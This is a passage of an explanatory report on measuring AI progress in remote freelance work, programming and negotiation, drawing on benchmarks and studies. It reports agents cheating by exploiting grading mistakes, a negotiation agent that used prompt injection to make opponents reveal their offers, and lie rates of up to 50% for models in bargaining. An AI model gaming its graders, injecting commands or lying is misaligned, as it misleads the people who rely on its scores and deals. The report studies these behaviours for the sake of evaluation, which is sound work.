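| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
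| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some articles give Fable 5's score as 16.1%, which was a provisional figure. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators could assess only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model.

A small difference between models, such as Opus 5.5's one-project lead over GPT-6 Astra, means little. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official results page, gives no margin of error. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the margin on Fable 5.2's score would be about 6 percentage points either way, which is far too small to explain its lead.

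The improvement between October 2025 and July 2026 came partly from better models and partly from the extra resources the researchers gave the AI. At launch, an agent could spend at most $30 on a project, and agents that operated a desktop computer had an hour by default. By July the limits were 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which cost more to use. The agents also had more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised each draft until it accepted one or the money ran out. The model still mattered a great deal, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had most of the same resources but scored at most about half as high as Fable 5.

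With a spending limit of $150, three-quarters of the median freelancer's price, the AI could pass on a cheap project and still cost an employer more than the person would. Mazeika and colleagues measure this separately with "autoflation", the percentage by which the cost of the whole set of projects falls if a client always chooses the cheapest acceptable option, human or AI. A fixed dollar limit also buys more work whenever AI prices fall, as they did with Fable 5.2 according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

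The Center for AI Safety says that the top score is doubling every three months, and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The doubling fits the record so far, but as Welingelichte Kringen points out, it cannot continue for long, because the score cannot exceed 100% and two more doublings would take it from 41.3% to 165%. The score also doesn't show how many jobs AI will replace. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) expects AI to disrupt work severely, but warns against reading 41.3% as a share of the world's jobs.

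The index also casts doubt on using a time horizon to describe AI's ability at mixed computer work, because a time horizon assumes that AI fails more often on longer tasks. In July, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. AI could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but it failed at some quick jobs, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music. A test for a varied category therefore has to sample different kinds of work as well as different lengths.

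### Why AI judges were too generous

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to see whether it could take over. The judge opened the AI's work and the professional's in real software, inspected both, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted its strictness on four earlier models until it passed about 3% of their work, close to the human evaluators' 3.3%. Then they used it, unchanged, on two models it had not seen:

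| Model | Human judges | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how such errors can happen. The client had supplied a scanned floor plan, photos and measurements, and wanted a redesigned bathroom with realistic pictures of the result. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface materials. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in 3D software and look at it from several sides. AI agents are still weak at operating such software, so the AI judge shares some of the weaknesses of the AI it is judging.

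The new setup may have made the problem worse. An agent that revises its work until an AI critic approves could learn to fix only what an AI notices. The earlier models' mistakes were also easier to spot. At launch, 18% of the deliverables had corrupted or unusable files, and some videos lasted 8 seconds instead of the 8 minutes the client had requested. A judge that can grade such work accurately may still be too lenient with work that looks finished.

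The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help a developer see whether a new version is better than the last. It can't show whether AI has matched people, because that depends on the actual pass rate. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about the automatic grader for GDPval, its benchmark of office tasks.

### Passing a test without having the skill

The bathroom picture is what the software engineer Steve Newman calls a "degenerate solution", a way to meet the wording of a milestone without the ability it was meant to reveal. His 2023 essay *Toward Better AI Milestones*, published on Second Thoughts, gives the example of the milestone "an AI publishes a work of fiction". A simple program called Racter met it in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 120-page book of stories, poems and imagined conversations. Newman argues that people were interested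 in the book only because a computer had written it. Any milestone of the form "an AI does X for the first time" has this weakness, since one fluke or one lenient judge is enough to meet it.

Tests can also fail because they measure something easier than the skill in question. GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023, but it lacked the memory and reliable reasoning that a practising lawyer needs. Newman proposes testing AI on real work that has economic value, because such a test is harder to pass by a shortcut.

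Using real work to measure AI has its own problem, because clients stop posting the jobs that AI can do. Newman considered measuring the share of open freelance jobs that AI could handle, but that share might stay near zero however good AI became. There are signs that what clients post is shifting. OpenAI and Upwork reported in November 2026 that demand for freelance work was changing as AI use grew, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work.

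The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem by using a fixed set of past projects. Newman had considered a fixed set for software tasks but thought it impractical, partly because the solutions might end up in AI training data and partly because the set could not include the people who would normally accept or reject the work. The index addresses the first difficulty by keeping most projects private and the second by having evaluators stand in for the client. But a fixed set becomes dated. Freelancers finished most of the projects with known completion dates in the five years before the index came out, so a score of 100% would mean that AI had matched the freelancers of that period.

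Vague wording can make a milestone hard to judge even when the task is realistic. One of Newman's milestones is that "significant numbers of people" rely on AI as an executive assistant. Newman admits that this is imprecise, and two forecasters could argue for years about whether it has happened. Newman thought only two of the essay's milestones met every requirement: an AI excelling in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and a robot doing the laundry in an unfamiliar house.

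### Precisely worded tasks

Researchers had already written more precise milestones for a 2016 survey of AI experts. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* lists 32 of them. Some of the best examples are short:

- Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop.
- Beat the best human players of the video game StarCraft 2 at least half the time, given only a video of the screen.
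- Beat the best players of the board game Go after training on no more games than those players have played.
- Handle telephone banking as well as human operators, including unusual requests, without annoying customers more than they do.

The laundry task specifies which people the AI must match, and at what quality and speed. The StarCraft task gives a success rate and limits what the AI can see, and the Go task limits how much practice it gets. Another item requires an AI that "routinely" proves theorems publishable in top mathematics journals "today". "Routinely" rules out a fluke, and "today" keeps the standard from rising if journals become more selective.

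Other items are weaker tests. An AI could meet the New York Times best-seller item with a book that people bought out of curiosity, which would repeat Racter's success on a larger scale. Hardly any of the 32 items specify how reliable the AI must be, and none limits its cost.

A precisely worded task can still be a poor test of a category. The list's main programming task is to write clear code for a simple sorting algorithm, which is a tiny part of what programmers do. None of the items is a business negotiation. A forecaster could correctly predict when AI will manage every task on the list and still have little idea when it will match people at programming or negotiation.

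### A complete test for negotiating by email

Here is one way to make all six decisions for part of the negotiation category, buying company supplies by email. The numbers are invented, and another tester could reasonably choose different ones.

| Decision | Answer |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 supplier contracts, drawn at random from those that 50 medium-sized companies agreed by email in 2026. Each is worth between $10,000 and $500,000. Price, delivery date and payment terms are all negotiable. The cases stay private. |
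| The other side | Professional salespeople who earn more if they get better terms. They do not know whether the buyer is a person or an AI. |
| Human baseline | 100 professional buyers with at least five years' experience. They are low-context workers and get the same briefing as the AI. Three of them negotiate each case separately. |
| Pass | The company puts a dollar value on every possible term, and on walking away, before anyone negotiates. The AI passes if its result is worth at least as much as the middle one of the three human results and it makes no serious error. |
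| Serious error | The AI lies, reveals the most the company would pay, or agrees to something the company has ruled out. |
| Judges | A spreadsheet calculates the value of each deal. Two purchasing experts, who do not know which buyer was the AI, check the emails for serious errors. A third settles disagreements. |
| Attempts | Five for each case, each with a different salesperson. All 1,000 negotiations count. |
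| Spending | No more money per case than the human buyers' average pay for it, and no more days. No human help. |
| Matched if | The AI passes at least 50% of the 1,000 negotiations and makes a serious error in no more than 1%. |

The 50% mark is about what a person would achieve, because a fourth buyer of the same ability would beat the middle of the three results half the time. An AI that passed 80% of the cases would be clearly better than the professionals.

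Without the rule on serious errors, an AI could pass the test by inventing a cheaper offer from a rival supplier to get a low price. The 1% limit may still be too high for some companies. At that rate, a company that holds 50 negotiations a year would have about a 39% chance of at least one serious error in a year, if errors are independent. Lowering that chance to 10% would require an error rate of about 0.2%, and the tester would need a much larger trial to measure it accurately.

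## How far has AI come in programming?

AI can now often finish self-contained programming tasks that would take a professional about a week. But when researchers at OpenAI give AI agents real jobs that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finish fewer than half of them without help. The two results come from different tasks and different ways of timing people and judging success. Much of the debate over AI and programming is about which result is the better guide.

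### How METR estimates a time horizon

The week-long figure is one of METR's time horizons, which measure task length in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method using 170 tasks. These are some of them:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out which of four files is a shell script, a list of commands for a computer to run |
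| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs up to 30 times faster |

METR calculates the human time for each task as the geometric mean of the professionals' successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. Each AI attempt counts as a pass or a fail. If a task gives a score instead of having a right answer, the AI must reach a target based on human performance to pass.

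METR then fits its curve of the AI's success rate against the logarithm of task length, so doubling a task's length lowers the odds of success by the same factor whether it goes from one minute to two or from one hour to two. If the curve has steepness β and crosses 50% at task length h, it crosses 80% at h / 4^(1/β). The shallower the curve, the further apart the 50% and 80% horizons are. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.58. On that curve, Opus 4.5 would succeed at about 71% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks.

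The time horizon is based on a 50% success rate for the AI, and the professionals often failed too. Only 286 of their 558 attempts at the tasks lasting a minute or more succeeded. METR leaves the failures out of the human times, so the time horizon compares an AI's success rate with how long people take when they succeed, not with how often they succeed.

### From five hours to a working week

The best horizon in METR's early data was 2 seconds, for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. By 2025 it was nearly two hours, having doubled about every seven months, and growth then sped up. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

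| Model | METR published the result in | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals are wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Lee explains that the test needs tasks a model can do and others it can't, so that the true horizon lies between them. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few that could show where its ability ended. Of the 228 tasks METR was using by then, only five would take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

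Longer tasks are expensive to add. To time one person on a 40-hour task, METR has to pay for a week of skilled work, and the attempt may fail. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it included 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those and used estimates for the other 26.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The new set of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%, although the models had not changed. Older models now looked worse and newer ones better, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

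Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI progress, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's tasks were too easy only if one accepts a 50% success rate. The tasks could still show improvement at 80% or 95%. At 80%, Mythos Preview's horizon was about 4 hours, according to the author and investor Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

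Agents also sometimes cheat, getting a passing score without doing the work, for example by exploiting a mistake in the program that grades it. METR looks for cheating by hand, with keyword searches and with AI, and several people then review the suspicious attempts and correct the scores. How cheating is scored matters most for the strongest models, because their horizons depend on a handful of long tasks. Counting a cheat as a success makes the horizon too long, but counting it as a failure may make it too short, since the agent might have been able to do the task honestly.

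### Longer and messier tasks

In November 2026, METR reported on a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times are again estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the earlier ones.

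Some of the new tasks have no answer that a computer can check. In one, models had to design a test of AI that METR could use in its research. METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few of these tasks to show how fast AI is improving at them.

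Kwa and colleagues had already looked for a similar weakness in the original tasks. They rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a task was unusual, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Models did worse on messy tasks than on clean ones of the same length but improved at a similar rate on both, which is some evidence that messiness delays progress without stopping it. However, even the messy tasks had automatic scoring, so the result may not extend to work that only a person can judge.

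### What OpenAI's agents do at work

The best public evidence on real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026). OpenAI studied the jobs its researchers gave to coding agents, rather than setting a test. It estimated how long each job would take a person and how often the agents finished without help.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
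|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Three of the figures below come from OpenAI's summary, and the other two come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) on the Russian site iXBT.

| Work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model | 79% |
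| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments in which to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Broader categories show a similar pattern. From August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They did better at watching, explaining and analysing than at building software that other people would depend on.

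The rise since March may not be entirely due to better models, because OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks researchers delegated may also have changed. The figures overstate the improvement if researchers learned what agents are good at and stopped giving them hopeless jobs, but understate it if researchers trusted them with harder jobs of the same length.

Agents can be very valuable to an expert even if they often fail. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and more than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said a team should give up 40% of its people rather than lose its coding agents for three months. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's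 *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). A researcher can become much more productive by starting several agents and keeping only what works, but still has to be able to recognise a failure.

### Do benchmark trends overstate what AI can do?

Naam argues that they do, by a wide margin. Using figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

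Naam compares these figures with what METR's chart would predict. METR has not measured every model, so Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score for general ability. METR's 80% horizon has doubled with each increase of about five points. Extending that pattern predicts horizons of about nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times the real figure, and about six hours at Google, 41 times the real figure. Naam also finds that the gap is growing. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks need tasks a computer can mark, which favours clear-cut problems over messy ordinary work.

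In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin also criticizes METR's tasks because they involve no other people or agents, rarely penalize mistakes and seldom require careful use of limited resources. He objects that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative group, and concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers.

METR and OpenAI may be timing different people, which is the best reply to Naam. METR times people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested some real tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI did about as well on these tasks as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

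If OpenAI's estimates reflect the speed of its own experienced staff, a job that takes them 16 minutes might take a contractor between 80 minutes and almost five hours. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to about two- to seven-fold. Naam accepts that context could explain a gap of up to ten-fold, but points out that the actual gaps are larger.

Context does not explain why the gap would grow. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. Suppose the typical job was 2.8 hours long in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one. Drawing METR's kind of curve through each month's two success rates gives these horizons:

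| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The estimate is weak because it fits a curve to only two points, and the 80% figures describe jobs much shorter than any in the two groups. But it still supports Naam's claim that reliable performance on real work is improving more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

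Naam notes that a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings, which would take about three years at five months each, so Naam's evidence does not show that programmers are safe for decades. Closing the gap would take much longer if employers need 80% reliability and progress at that level stays as slow as it seems to have been in 2026.

Progress on METR's tasks has been faster than Greenblatt expected in late 2025, when extending the trend gave a 50% horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. But Greenblatt's path to powerful AI by March 2027 also required a 90% success rate by September 2026 on engineering jobs that take a few weeks at an AI company. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour jobs in October. Even if those jobs would take an engineer new to the company 18 times as long, or about two to four weeks, 35% is far short of 90%.

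### Writing, maintaining and deciding

People disagree about how far AI has come in programming partly because they treat programming as one skill. AI is strongest at writing new code to a clear specification, somewhat weaker at maintaining a large codebase, and weakest at deciding what to build.

METR's time horizon mostly measures work with a clear specification. AI has matched professionals with little prior context on many such tasks that take up to several days, if a 50% success rate is enough. Nobody has shown the same at a 99% success rate. A complete specification matters more for some models than others. GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

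Benchmark scores no longer separate the leading models very clearly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with results on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 and eight other tests. Mowshowitz found that on most of the nine, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had similar best scores, but OpenAI's reached any given score much more cheaply.

Maintaining software means repairing and extending existing code, often without breaking a system that people are using. The well-known benchmark SWE-bench Verified tests part of this skill with problems from large public projects such as the web framework Django. It includes only problems with clear descriptions and automatic checks. A maintainer usually also has to work out what a vague complaint means and write code that colleagues can understand later. METR found that AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole than when the work is scored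 automatically.

OpenAI's 25% success rate for code that runs its models is probably the figure that comes closest to measuring maintenance, since such code has to fit into a large system already in use. Agents help more with finding faults. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours Everyday Than Human Researchers* reports that researchers now ask for less help on an internal support channel, and that one team has ended its support sessions with human staff.

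Agents have also found it hard to improve code that experts have already refined. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and each further 1% gain cost roughly $2,500 in human work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each AI could spend up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. A person with the same budget would be expected to gain about 4%. Newer models have since overtaken both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and might do better on this task.

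Most of the evidence on deciding what to build comes from AI research, where the choice is which idea to try. It is an imperfect guide to ordinary software, where the choice depends more on what customers want. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers working on the first stage of training said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another's idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

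OpenAI's agents also did little high-level planning between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). They may be bad at it, or researchers may prefer to choose their own projects. Usage figures cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a success rate for delegated work is weak evidence about decisions that people rarely delegate. METR's test-design task is more direct evidence because the models had to attempt it. None produced a design that METR would use.

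## How far has AI come in negotiation?

In short written negotiations over a price, GPT-5 did better than trained business students. When several terms were open at once, the students did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and newer ones have overtaken it. Most other experiments have AI agents negotiate with each other, which can show which agent is stronger but not whether it could replace a human negotiator.

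### Scoring a deal

Suppose a seller will take no less than $400 for a machine and a buyer will pay no more than $600. These limits are their reservation prices, and each depends on what that side could get by walking away, such as another buyer's offer. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off, and the $200 difference is the surplus they split. If they settle at $520, the seller gains $120 and the buyer $80, so the seller gets 60% of the surplus.

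When price is the only issue, one side's gain is the other's loss. A second issue can change that. Say the machine normally takes four weeks to arrive. Delivering it in one week would cost the seller $30 in overtime but would be worth $100 to the buyer. They could agree on fast delivery at a higher price:

| | $520, four weeks | $570, one week |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's gain | $120 | $140 |
| Buyer's gain | $80 | $130 |
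| Joint gain | $200 | $270 |
| Seller's share | 60% | 52% |

Both sides prefer the second deal, although the seller's share is smaller. Researchers therefore also report the joint gain, often as a percentage of the largest joint gain possible. The four-week deal scores 74% on that measure. If a deal is worth u to one side and walking away is worth b, that side's share is (u − b) / P, where P is the joint gain.

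How often a negotiator reaches a deal matters too. One who takes 80% of the surplus but closes half the deals averages 40%, while one who takes 55% and closes 90% of deals averages about 50%.

The last common measure is how the other side feels afterwards, as reported in a questionnaire. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites evidence that people who leave one negotiation satisfied tend to get better terms in the next, though pride in a good result can hurt them later.

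### How an AI agent bargains

The agent starts with private instructions that give its role, the value of each possible term and the value of walking away. It then exchanges messages with the other side and uses the replies to estimate what that side wants and how much it will concede. A sensible rule is to accept an offer that is worth more than walking away if another round is unlikely to bring a better one, and to leave if no such offer comes.

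Some agents do all this with the model alone, and others use a scaffold. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a scaffold with two parts. One tracks the state of the talks and infers the other side's preferences, and the other sets goals and tactics for each round. PieArena itself is a set of negotiation exercises adapted from MBA courses, each with up to six rounds of free-form messages. If there is no deal by then, each side gets only what walking away is worth to it.

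### AI against people

PieArena also provides the most direct comparison with people. Students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school bargained in writing with GPT-5, with course credit and a cash lottery as incentives.

| Exercise | Sessions analysed | Students' share | GPT-5's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of a property, price only | 68 | 39.7% | 60.3% |
| Job offer, several terms | 40 | 53.8% | 46.2% |

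GPT-5's lead on price is too large to explain by chance, and it held with and without the scaffold. The students' lead on the job offer is not statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 matches or exceeds trained students, but 40 sessions are too few to show that the two are equal. However, the students had just been coached in this kind of negotiation, so most people would probably have done worse.

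The price result has a different weakness. GPT-5 was always the buyer, and the exercise may favour buyers, so a person in that role might also have taken 60%. Zhu and colleagues correct for role advantages when they rank models against each other, but the comparison with students needs people to play the buyer against other people. The email test described earlier avoids this problem because human buyers negotiate the same cases as the AI.

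A 2026 study by Chen and Huang comes closer to that design. People playing retailers bargained with AI suppliers over wholesale price and quantity, and in most conditions the results resembled those already established for bargaining between two people. The AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only offers.

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), the source of that summary, also reports an experiment showing that people treat an AI opponent differently from a human one. Participants divided 100 points with either another person or a GPT-based agent. The two sides took turns making up to three offers, and the points lost value with delay. After one rejection, a point was worth 60% of its original value to the first player and 40% to the second.

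People offered less to the AI than to other people. In another version of the experiment, the AI's earnings could benefit a human participant, much as a company benefits from its agent's deals. People then accepted unfair offers from the AI more readily, but they did not make it significantly better offers. An AI as skilled as a human negotiator might therefore get worse terms just because the other side knows it is an AI.

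Other evidence is less favourable to AI. *LLM Rationalis?* compares people with four language models, including in six scenarios where one side had more power. People adapted to the situation and worked out the other side's position. The models stayed near the extremes of the range where a deal was possible, however much power they had. The study also found that better models did not negotiate better, which PieArena contradicts. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested models in nine difficult settings, such as facing a monopolist or a deceptive opponent. It found that the models lacked strategic depth and adapted poorly to people, although further training helped considerably.

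An older system, Meta's Cicero, did well against people at a very different kind of negotiation. In 2022 it played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances through private messages, and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. The ranking doesn't isolate negotiating skill, because success also depends on choosing good moves. Players can also break any promise without legal consequences.

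### AI against AI

Some experiments compare AI negotiating with AI to people negotiating with people. In a PieArena job-offer exercise, 23 pairs of students achieved 87% of the largest possible joint gain on average. Pairs of identical AI agents scored as follows:

| Model | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 86% |

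GPT-5 was significantly better than the students even without the scaffold. The other two models were significantly worse than the students only without it. These results don't show how well the same agents would find joint gains with a person, who may be less open or have less obvious preferences than a second copy of the model.

Groups can also reach similar totals through very different behaviour. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), Qian, Zhu and colleagues had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then gave AI groups the same starting chips and private values. In the medium version of the game, people achieved 59% of the possible gain and AI groups up to 62%. People made offers that looked fair, but others often rejected them. The AI agents made generous offers and accepted most of those they received. This works when all the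 agents are generous, but a tough human opponent could take advantage of it. The models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now very old.

The largest experiment is a competition that MIT researchers ran in February 2025. Entrants wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with each other over a chair, a rental contract and a job. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports 253 entrants and about 120,000 negotiations. The published version covers more than 180,000, according to GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the competition tested the instructions and is weak evidence of how well AI can negotiate.

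Friendly agents did better overall because they closed more deals, though they took less from those deals than forceful agents took from theirs. One agent, "The Art of the Deal", was told to win by ruthless tactics, and its opponents often walked away. Another, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get value out of the deal. It did well both at closing deals and at getting value from them.

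The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked out in writing its goals, the importance of each issue, its walk-away price and the other side's likely priorities before it made an offer. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, the 99th for joint gain and the 97th for how the other side felt.

People also negotiated with the MIT agents, 1,550 times by the first count. Their ratings of the experience agreed moderately well with those given by AI opponents. Vaccaro and colleagues do not compare the terms people and agents obtained, so the competition provides no human baseline for bargaining skill.

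### When one side has the better model

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents spent a week in December 2025 buying and selling real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each of whom had a $100 budget. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted, and the agents then bargained without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

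Anthropic ran three more versions of the market with the same people and goods. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. Opus agents also closed about two more deals per person. One sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

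The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice, and they rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. If stronger agents cost more, the people who can afford them could gain at the expense of others without those others noticing.

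Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices those sellers had asked for. Instructions mattered a great deal in the MIT competition, but its entrants refined theirs over several days and all used one model, while Anthropic's employees gave a few preferences in an interview that took less than ten minutes. Neither experiment shows how the employees would have done if they had haggled for themselves. Nor does a Yale analysis of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, which Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations* (2026) reported in December.

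### Agents that give too much away

An AI agent uses the same model to read its opponent's messages and to follow its owner's instructions. This leaves it open to prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in an ordinary message. The MIT agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", used such commands to make opponents reveal the offers they were prepared to make, then pushed back on anything worse. Its opponents rated it among the worst 4% to deal with.

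Walsh points out in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a person would probably see that such a request was improper. An agent can therefore rank high against other AI without being good at bargaining with people. People have also tricked AI. In *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023), some gave a model misleading context that it could not reason through. Today's models reason far better than those of 2023 or GPT-4o-mini, but the experiments with newer models mostly use opponents who bargain normally.

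Agents can also accept a bad deal without being tricked. Most of the models in PieArena always kept to their limits, but GPT-4.1 accepted terms worse than walking away in about 2% of cases and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 did so in 5%. These figures understate the problem for AI in general, because Zhu and colleagues had screened out models that failed to walk away from a sale in which no price suited both sides. The strongest models have largely overcome another weakness, arithmetic. GPT-4.1 calculated the value of deals correctly only 5% of the time, while GPT-5.2 always did.

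Lying is harder to fix. Zhu and colleagues used an AI judge, checked against human annotators, and found lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% when it negotiated several issues and 50% when it negotiated only price, perhaps because claims about costs or rival quotes are hard to check. Agents that lied more than their opponents also took a slightly larger share of the surplus. The email test described earlier counts a lie as a serious error and allows serious errors in at most 1% of negotiations. These models would fail that test, however good their terms were, unless instructions can stop them from lying.

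### Is negotiation nearly matched?

AI can arguably negotiate at a professional level. GPT-5 held its own against trained students, whom Zhu and colleagues consider comparable to professionals, and newer models are probably stronger. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents for supplier deals.

However, commercial use is weak evidence that AI negotiates as well as people. In 2022, Walmart adopted an automated system to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled individually. Without the system, those contracts would not have been renegotiated, so it could save money even if it bargained worse than a professional buyer.

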